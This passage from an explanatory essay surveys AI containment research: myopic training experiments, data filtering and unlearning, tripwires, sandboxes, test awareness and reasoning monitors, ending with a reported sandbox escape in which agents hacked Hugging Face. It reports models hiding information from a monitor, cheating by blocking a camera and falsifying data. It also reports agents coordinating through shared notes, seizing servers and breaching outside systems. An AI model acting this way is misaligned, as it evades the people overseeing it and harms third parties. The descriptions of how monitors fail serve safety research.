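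These environments are very small, and Krueger and colleagues built the incentive into them, so the results don't show how often such problems occur in practice. But they show that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee myopia, because any other process that selects among learners can favor those with better long-term results. For example, the chemical company could train ten catalyst systems myopically, then keep those whose plants had performed best over a year. Bengio and colleagues guard against this mistake by forbidding developers to choose predictors by how well their published forecasts turned out.

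### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, combines myopic training with an overseer's judgment of how much each step will help later. Their experiments compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the same feedback but also credits earlier steps with later rewards.

In the first experiment, a language model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. If the task is to identify prime numbers, for example, ten tests that all use primes would be correct, but a program that always answers "yes" would pass them. Ordinary training taught the model this kind of shortcut. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with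 MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

In the second experiment, the model must rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the new text. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English woman than for a Welsh one.

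The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for revealing nationality, but ordinary training still taught it to hide the information. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can create a hidden code, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

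The third experiment is a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The task ends when the camera detects a block going in. The intended solution, pushing in one block, would earn 0.90 if it took 10 steps. An agent that first blocked the camera and then pushed in both blocks might take 25 steps and earn 1.75. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, while the fully myopic agent with good guidance pushed in one block and finished.

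In the same experiment, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task as the researchers added errors to the overseer's guidance. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the cheat. In a real plant, nobody would know in advance which horizons met both conditions, or whether any did.

### Foresight and its costs

The experiments give little idea of how much useful performance MONA would lose on other tasks, because both tasks contained a cheat that a model could learn through ordinary training. In the loan task, MONA lost only the points that came from forbidden information, and in the programming task it produced better code. Where the reward is accurate, MONA would lose useful performance. Farquhar and colleagues think, for example, that it would have had difficulty learning AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against the champion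 Lee Sedol, because expert players at first took the move for a blunder.

The method also fails if the overseer relies too much on results. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment of the rewritten application with a trial run in which a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision. The agent learned to influence that copy through its tone, and nationality again affected the outcome. This supports part of Ngo's argument, since feedback from actual outcomes makes an overseer's job easier but can restore the incentive that myopic training was meant to remove.

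A better forecaster doesn't necessarily solve this. The company could ask a prediction market how much each step would help its catalyst system. Traders who noticed a hidden trick might correctly predict that it would earn a high reward, and the company would then approve the step without understanding why it was rated highly. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task herself, but that also restricts the system most. They expect the best compromise will often be to ask how useful the action looks if the system continues the work.

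MONA's creators don't recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first. But they warn that training against a monitor can teach a system to evade it, much as weak antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They advise against combining a reward from a monitor with full-horizon training unless developers are willing to accept hidden reasoning. In 2025 they described multi-step reinforcement learning as increasingly common for language-model systems.

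The length of task that a system can complete does not reveal how it was trained. A system trained with MONA could work on a catalyst for months if the overseer had approved each kind of step. A system rewarded only at the end of a thousand-step episode could still fail at any task longer than an hour. To know whether training was myopic, developers have to check which later results affected the reward for earlier actions.

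Even then, they would know only about the objective. In an excerpt from his report on scheming, posted on the EA Forum, Carlsmith argues that training systems to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. He applies this both to long episodes and to short ones meant to teach long-term planning. MONA is close to the second case because its overseer rewards far-sighted steps. It removes the incentive to set up cheating at a later step, but a system that learns to plan a year of research might also come to care about the results at the end of that year.

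## Stunting after 2014: withholding knowledge and skill

A myopic system can still know everything that was in its training data. Stunting can withhold some of that knowledge, but early proposals after Bostrom's book still relied heavily on limiting hardware. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed holding an AI to roughly human limits by capping its speed and working memory, and perhaps copying some human biases. They estimated that a brain stores at most 10¹⁵ bits, but considered anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe for an AI because that is about enough for an offline copy of Wikipedia.

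The storage limit is now outdated. A language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a model of that size is now fairly weak. At half a byte per parameter, it would take up 3.5 gigabytes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves thought hardware limits were insufficient, since a slow system might still reason better than people or buy computing power online.

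In 2023 the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in his post *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* that a language model in a high-stakes job should know only what the job requires. Developers could work from a whitelist, keeping only the knowledge the task needs, or from a blacklist, removing specific dangerous knowledge. For the catalyst system, a whitelist might contain chemistry and English, and a blacklist might contain nerve agents. A whitelist protects against dangers nobody has thought of, but it is hard to apply because training a model further on one task does not make it forget everything else. Most of the experiments that followed used blacklists.

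### Removal and suppression

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability, which only hides it, from removing it. A model with a suppressed capability is like a chemist who has sworn never to discuss nerve agents but still knows how to make them. One way to tell suppression from removal is fine-tuning, a short period of further training. If the capability returns after far less training than it would take to learn from nothing, the model probably never lost it.

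The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, reports that her team found it trivial and cheap to strip the safeguards from several such models. Developers who want a limit to survive such modification have to remove the capability itself, which they can attempt before, during or after the main training.

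### Filtering the training data

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. To filter the text, they choose a subject to exclude, use a program to score each document for that subject, and discard documents that score above a threshold. They then train a new model on the rest and compare it with a model trained on all the text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data so that the models would lack knowledge related to biological weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filter first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. A small language model then selected which of those documents to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter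 version skipped the second step and discarded every document the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of those in the main stage of pretraining.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used questions from the test in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover knowledge close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, without the most sensitive details. Random guessing earns 25%, but always choosing the longest answer earns 46% on the biology part, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology.

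They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models largely resisted this, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more. They expect finding good data to be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

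A study of models that learn from protein sequences supports that explanation. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the models' training data. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but mostly kept their performance on other proteins, and strict filtering worked better in larger models. But fine-tuning on sequences from the missing virus families restored the lost performance, for about $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

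At $2.50 an hour for one chip, $80 buys 32 chip-hours. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. Since the two attacks were of similar size, the different outcomes probably have more to do with the data and the type of model than with computing power. In the protein study, the attacker had exactly the kind of data that the filter had removed. Developers sometimes cite filtering as a reason it is safe to release a model's weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of the same study. That justification is weak if the missing data are easy to get.

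At the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) also tried filtering. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that they removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on questions testing harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a reduction of a third, because the margin over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. But a model that starts only 8.7 points above chance doesn't have much dangerous knowledge to lose, so the result is better evidence that filtering does little harm to other abilities than that it would make a strong model safe.

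Filtering whole documents can also waste good data. A biology article might contain two sentences about drug doses, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did.

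Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model, which counts against the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to avoid it.

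### Unlearning

Filtering requires training a new model, which is expensive if developers discover a danger late. Unlearning changes a model they already have. They collect examples of what it should forget and what it should retain, then adjust its parameters. In a simple version, training minimizes

λE(retain) − E(forget)

where E is the model's prediction error on each set and λ sets how much the retained abilities matter. The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at the forbidden material. Error has no upper limit, so this can go too far and damage the rest of the model.

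Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, works on the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each piece of text. If h is that list before the change and h′ the list afterwards, the method aims for

h′ = h on harmless text, and h · h′ = 0 on harmful text

The second condition makes the new activity perpendicular to the old, which is meant to disrupt the model's processing of harmful text. In ordinary tests, circuit breaking matched the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated encyclopedia articles, the circuit-broken model quickly regained its knowledge of the forbidden biology, while the filtered models did not. The articles had not taught it that biology, so it must still have had the knowledge after circuit breaking.

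Such failures are common. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which rephrasing a question or translating it into another language brought out information that a model had supposedly forgotten. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that much of the information may remain in the parameters, and that some methods make a model produce nonsense without cleanly removing the skill.

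Newer methods have not solved this. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut a 4-billion-parameter model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4%. But the model's score on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%, so it kept about 95% of its advantage over guessing. The paper concludes that the method mainly teaches the model to refuse. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that slows relearning more than several older ones but still falls short of retraining the model without the data.

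Suppression can still help when an attacker gives the model the knowledge that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could find the missing information in the abstract. Models with circuit breaking mostly could not use the abstracts, and combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

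O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching false biology to models trained on filtered data. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on questions about the withheld knowledge.

### Knowledge in removable parts

A third technique lets the model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part that developers can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests this on a model trained on Wikipedia, with some parameters reserved for biology. When the model trains on an article labeled as biology, only the reserved parameters change, and the developers delete them after training.

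This method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the model keeps what it learns from it. With reserved parameters, an unlabeled biology article still mostly changes the parameters that already deal with biology, so deleting those parameters removes much of what the article taught. The method also gave a better balance between what the model lost and what it kept than either a filter that discarded only biology or one that also discarded medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences.

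*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its main example is a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch each module on or off, so they get 16 versions from one training run, whereas with filtering they would need 16 runs. Anthropic, where two members of the team work, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason.

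Roland and colleagues found that a model with one subject's module switched off behaved much like a model trained without that subject, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. AE Studio, the company that led the work, says the knowledge stayed removed when its researchers tried to restore it by fine-tuning, whereas the same attack restored nearly all the knowledge removed by a leading unlearning method. These are early results from the method's inventors, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

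### The stunting dilemma, tested

Bostrom's dilemma was that too little stunting is unsafe and too much is useless. The filtering and module experiments show that developers can reduce a model's ability in one subject without affecting most others, which gives them options between the two extremes.

However, Bostrom was mainly worried about an AI that could make itself more intelligent, and no model in these experiments came close to that. To prevent this kind of self-improvement, developers would have to remove skill in programming and AI research rather than facts about viruses. One reader of Casper's post pointed out that coding ability is not a list of facts, though it still seemed possible to remove. The Lisp module is a small step toward removing it, but Roland and colleagues deliberately kept other code in the main part of the model. Removing all programming skill would make the catalyst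 system much less useful, because it has to write simulations.

The dilemma also arises when knowledge is both useful and dangerous. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information needed to make a biological weapon is also needed to make a vaccine or an antidote. Chen and colleagues found that the main drawback of filtering too aggressively was lower ability in ordinary chemistry and biology.

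Modules help when different people need different knowledge, since a hospital could have the virology module and a bank could do without it. Modules help much less when one person needs both sides of a subject. If the chemical company switches on the toxicology module to check a catalyst, the system has everything in that module for as long as the check lasts.

Even a clean removal may not last if the model can work out what is missing. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model could rebuild a method of chemical synthesis by combining harmless facts it has kept. Suppose that a procedure has ten missing steps, and that the model can infer each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the whole procedure right is

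q¹⁰

This is about 0.1% when q is 0.5, about 35% when q is 0.9, and about 90% when q is 0.99. A modest improvement in reasoning can therefore make an effective filter a poor one. A system that can test each step and try again is even more likely to succeed.

Rathi and Radford, like Maiwald and colleagues, found that filtering has more effect in larger models. But they compared filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size, up to 3 billion parameters, and did not measure how well a much stronger reasoner could reconstruct what it had never read. Another reader of Casper's post saw some benefit in filtering even if a model could reconstruct the missing knowledge, because it might have to reason through the steps in writing, where a monitor could catch it.

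Selective removal therefore escapes the dilemma in some cases. It works best when the dangerous knowledge is specialized, hard to find elsewhere and hard to infer, and when the system is not a very strong reasoner. It offers much less protection against the superintelligence that Bostrom had in mind.

### Misuse by people and systems with their own aims

Almost all of this research concerns people who misuse a model, so it focuses on how much the model adds to what they could do anyway. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can give a model a search tool could also search for the information himself, so the model may not help him much. That reasoning doesn't apply to a system with harmful aims of its own, which can read what it finds and doesn't need to be more useful to anyone than a search engine. The test with the biology abstracts is therefore more worrying when the system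 itself has harmful aims than when a person misuses it. A company that relied on ignorance to restrain such a system would also have to control what it could look up, which requires something like a box.

The fine-tuning attacks are less directly relevant, because a system could carry one out on itself only if it could change its own parameters or train a copy. But the experiments also provide evidence about whether the knowledge is gone, which matters whether a person or the system itself might use it. A hostile system could fail a biology test on purpose, but one that still lacks a skill after being trained on it for thousands of steps is unlikely to be pretending.

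A model's refusal of dangerous requests is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge to fulfil them. Refusal training affects what a model is inclined to do, so in Bostrom's terms it is closer to motivation selection than to stunting. A system with hostile aims might still use its dangerous knowledge for its own purposes.

A system working against its operators would need to deceive people and make plans, and those skills may also be harder to remove than knowledge of how to build a weapon. Building a weapon takes precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, whereas examples of deception and planning are everywhere in human writing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. In other researchers' experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behavior.

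Some knowledge useful to a hostile system is narrower, such as how an AI could scheme or sabotage its operators' work. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe this. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, O'Brien describes an early project to measure how much common training data discusses AI safety, including control and evaluation methods, and to see how models behave without that material. A catalyst system that had never read about honeypots might be less likely to recognize a fake network port. But it would also be less help to anyone designing a honeypot, and a clever system might still guess that its operators would test it.

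### A new grouping

Siddiqui and colleagues argue in their position paper that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment, which aims to make a model follow human intentions and values. What people want from a model depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as, for example, a question for a class. They therefore want some limits to hold no matter who asks or why, such as never giving detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal.

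They consider the objection that a perfectly aligned model would need no such limits, and reply that alignment depends too much on context to be the only protection. They also address the objection that knowledge in large models is too interconnected to remove cleanly, answering that making it more expensive to recover would still stop most realistic attackers. The results in *Deep Ignorance* support that answer, though the $80 attack on protein models shows that the added expense can be very small.

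Even with a hard limit, someone has to judge where vaccine research ends and forbidden guidance begins. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the dual-use problem but do not say where to draw that line.

They sort methods by the stage at which developers apply them, in three layers:

| Layer in 2026 | Method | Nearest place in Bostrom's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering or carefully selecting training data | Capability control: stunting |
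| Learning | Unlearning | Capability control: stunting |
| Learning | Training on refusals or human preferences | Motivation selection |
| System | Filters on outputs, limits on tools | Capability control: boxing |
| System | Monitors that read a model's reasoning | Capability control: tripwires |

Siddiqui and colleagues define capability control as restricting what a model is permitted to do, while Bostrom defined it as limiting what a system can do. Their definition includes training on human preferences, which Bostrom would have counted as shaping motives. It leaves out slow hardware and incentives, which he counted as capability control.

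They group stunting separately from boxing and identify a different main weakness in each layer. Data filters miss documents, further training can reverse what a model has learned to suppress, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can discard the controls around it. A developer choosing between these methods would learn little from the AI-box experiment, because none of these weaknesses depends on a gatekeeper the system can persuade.

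## Tripwires and boxes after 2014: tests, monitoring and sandboxes

A catalyst system that has never read about nerve agents could still tamper with its instruments or break into another company's computers. Boxes and tripwires limit what a system can do with the skills it keeps. Bostrom listed them as separate methods. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy explained how each can make up for a weakness in the other.

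An AI with full control of its hardware could find its tripwires and remove them. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted security boundaries inside the box, with the monitoring software, including the tripwires, in a part of the computer that the AI can't read or change.

Tripwires also make a box harder to break. Suppose the catalyst system needs fifteen attempts to get through every layer of its box, and each attempt independently has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance that it gets out unnoticed is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. Without alarms, it could fail any number of times and learn from each failure.

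Babcock and colleagues found that critical flaws had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they looked at. They recommended combining several kinds of sandbox, so that a single flaw would not let the AI out. Unplugging the network cable would not be enough, because the AI could still falsify its test results or tamper with the monitors.

Babcock and colleagues also addressed the complaint that boxes make a system useless. Earlier work had mostly assumed a superintelligence and proposed measures that few researchers would accept, such as limiting the AI to a handful of yes-or-no answers. They called this heavy containment and described two less burdensome levels. Light containment uses ordinary tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers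 between runs.

They describe two kinds of tripwire. A technical tripwire monitors how a program runs and might go off if the program modifies itself. A semantic tripwire checks the program's thoughts or plans for warning signs, such as an intention to deceive. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires because nobody knew what algorithms an advanced AI would use. They also warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms.

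### A tripwire made of negative rewards

The ideal agent in the 2018 survey by Everitt and colleagues needs no alarm, and would rather stop existing than collect negative rewards. It comes from *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016). The agent assigns a probability to everything it might observe next, and these probabilities may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the agent's estimate of the chance that it will observe nothing more and take no further action. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximizing agent treats this outcome exactly like a permanent state with a reward of zero.

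Suppose the catalyst system expects 0.8 points a step for ten more steps. Continuing is worth 8 points and ending its existence is worth 0, so it continues. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −2 points, so it ends its existence instead. In most models, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change an agent's choices, because all its options lose equally, but here ending its existence is still worth 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

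This approach is attractive because designers do not have to specify a forbidden action or enforce a rule, so the agent has no rule to get around. However, the agent shuts down when it becomes *able* to, which may be long before or long after it becomes dangerous. A weak system that could reach its own off switch would use it immediately. Its operators would have to keep the switch out of reach until the system was about as capable as they could tolerate, which requires a well-calibrated box. Until then, the system would have an incentive to get someone to shut it down, and might misbehave to achieve this. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

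An agent that has to learn about its environment can also underestimate danger, because it never observes its own death and lowers its estimate of a risk each time it survives. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% chance of ending its existence each time. After taking the action twenty times and surviving, it would put the probability that the action is dangerous at about 11%, even if the action really is dangerous. A system looking for a way to end its existence might therefore give up on an unreliable off switch.

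### Tripwires that leave the decision to people

The tripwires that AI companies have adopted are less drastic than Bostrom's, which shuts the system down automatically. Most of the companies' tripwires alert people or oblige them to act.

| Form | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's tripwire | Forbidden behavior, ability or content | Automatic shutdown |
| Capability threshold | Results showing a dangerous skill | The developer strengthens its safeguards or delays |
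| Hidden behavioral test | Misconduct in a staged situation | The developer retrains, restricts or withholds the model |
| Monitoring | Reasoning or actions that look dangerous | Software blocks the action, or a person decides whether to stop the work |

Capability thresholds most closely resemble Bostrom's tests of ability. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI twelve years earlier, used "tripwire" for a skill that could cause a catastrophe and therefore calls for strong safeguards. A developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if necessary. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky's main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

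Karnofsky wanted to reserve such promises for skills that might emerge fairly soon and for dangers that are hard to guard against at short notice. The danger also had to be large, such as a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage. A talent for fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defenses after the first incidents. Two of his six candidates concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and one concerns automating AI research. The other is persuasion, the skill that worried critics of boxing. He would measure it by its effect per dollar, for example how many voters change their minds.

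For each threshold, Karnofsky proposed starting with the hardest test that is practical to run. For chemical weapons, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making such a weapon. Developers can then design easier-to-run tests of skills that the hard task requires. A model that fails an easier test would presumably fail the hard one too, but a model that passes might still be far from dangerous. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) similarly proposes using earlier skills to make existing thresholds more practical. This reasoning assumes that the model is trying to pass.

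OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on one test of developing exploits. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

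OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of the model and wider monitoring. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it paused internal work that did not meet the new rules until that work complied, and then released the model. Bostrom's kind of tripwire would have stopped the system when it reached the threshold. Karnofsky's kind lets the system continue with safeguards, so its value depends on whether those safeguards are good enough for the capability that triggered them.

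### Whether a test can stay hidden

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens both thresholds and behavioral tests. Researchers usually look for it in the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working toward an answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

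Later figures are higher in some settings. In Apollo's tests at a very high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of these cases, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. Realism probably explains part of the gap between Apollo's results and OpenAI's, since Apollo staged its situations and OpenAI started from real work. When another model was shown each original alongside its replay and had to pick the original, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had been unable to tell them apart.

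How much awareness matters depends on how complete it is. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction a of its tests, behaves well in all of those, and misbehaves at rate m in the others. Testers then observe a rate of

m(1 − a)

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra had recognized half of its runs as tests and behaved well in them only for that reason, its rate in the other half would have been about 0.34%, still far below Sol's. If it had recognized 99%, its rate in the rest would have been 17%. A model can recognize a test without saying so in its chain of thought, so nobody knows which figure is closer. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

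OpenAI also ran a honeypot test. It gave models very difficult hacking exercises that required retrieving a hidden string of text from an assigned target, and it placed a second string on a nearby server that the models had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, Sol attacked that server in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. Sol sometimes reasoned about how the testers had built the trap. If it attacked in any of those runs, a tripwire can work even when the model recognizes it.

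Recognizing a test can also make a model less careful. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated. But OpenAI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorized actions in real security incidents.

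### Reading a model's reasoning

Bostrom feared that some neural networks might be impossible to scan for deceptive thoughts. Reasoning models partly avoid this problem because they write much of their thinking in ordinary language. Having another model monitor that text amounts to a semantic tripwire. OpenAI uses such monitors on all of Astra's internal work with tools, and they alert staff who can stop it. A separate reviewer in OpenAI's coding product blocks individual commands that it classifies as unsafe. This is closer to Bostrom's automatic response, although the model can continue with the rest of its task. In one test, Sol tried to get around the reviewer in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

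A monitor of this kind can read only what the model writes, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's because it tends to be shorter and more often leaves out evidence of misbehavior. Astra can also control its reasoning better. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra obeyed in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then correctly identified a historical figure.

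That question required only memory. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a harder task inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. But Astra can do many more such tasks than earlier models could. A monitor that also sees the model's actions catches more. When OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage and conceal it, a sensitive monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly all the successful attempts. The company's working system sometimes failed to rate an attempt as urgent enough to alert the security team. Actions are also poor evidence of some kinds of misconduct, such as failing a test on purpose, where a model may do exactly what an incapable one would.

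*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong post, predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably no longer be able to do its present job. Some safety experts are also worried about Astra's reported design. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work between written words. The experts' main fear is that other companies will copy the technique. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It says it will not let monitorability decline beyond some limit without new ways to check alignment, and it treats monitoring as an extra protection behind the model's own good behavior.

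### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

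The sandbox was supposed to keep the models off the internet. They could get software from an internal server that supplied approved packages, and this permitted channel became their main way out. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives this sequence:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for one another on the server, then reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed both |
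| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Discovered the takeover, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Got out through another flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the breach |
| July 19–20 | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, linked it to Hugging Face and stopped the test |
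| July 23–25 | | Shut down the family of models, then stopped all training and use of the main one |

A tripwire had therefore gone off 23 days before OpenAI stopped the test. If the June alert had stopped the run automatically, as Bostrom's tripwire would have, OpenAI might have found the problem before anyone outside was harmed. Automatic stops would also have interrupted some harmless runs, which is presumably why a person had the final say. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. The staff investigated the June alert but misjudged its importance, whereas Babcock and colleagues had worried about developers who ignore alarms.

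The July 19 alert came six days after the breach ended and concerned activity inside OpenAI that played no part in the breach. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI made the connection when it found stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them.

The notes on the server also defeated a precaution Armstrong had recommended in 2012, wiping the system after each run. Each run had its own container, but the runs shared a server, so one agent's discoveries were available to the next. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

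Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The missed alert in June falls outside that period, so OpenAI is the only source for it. The reviewers relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which an expert told Fortune was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

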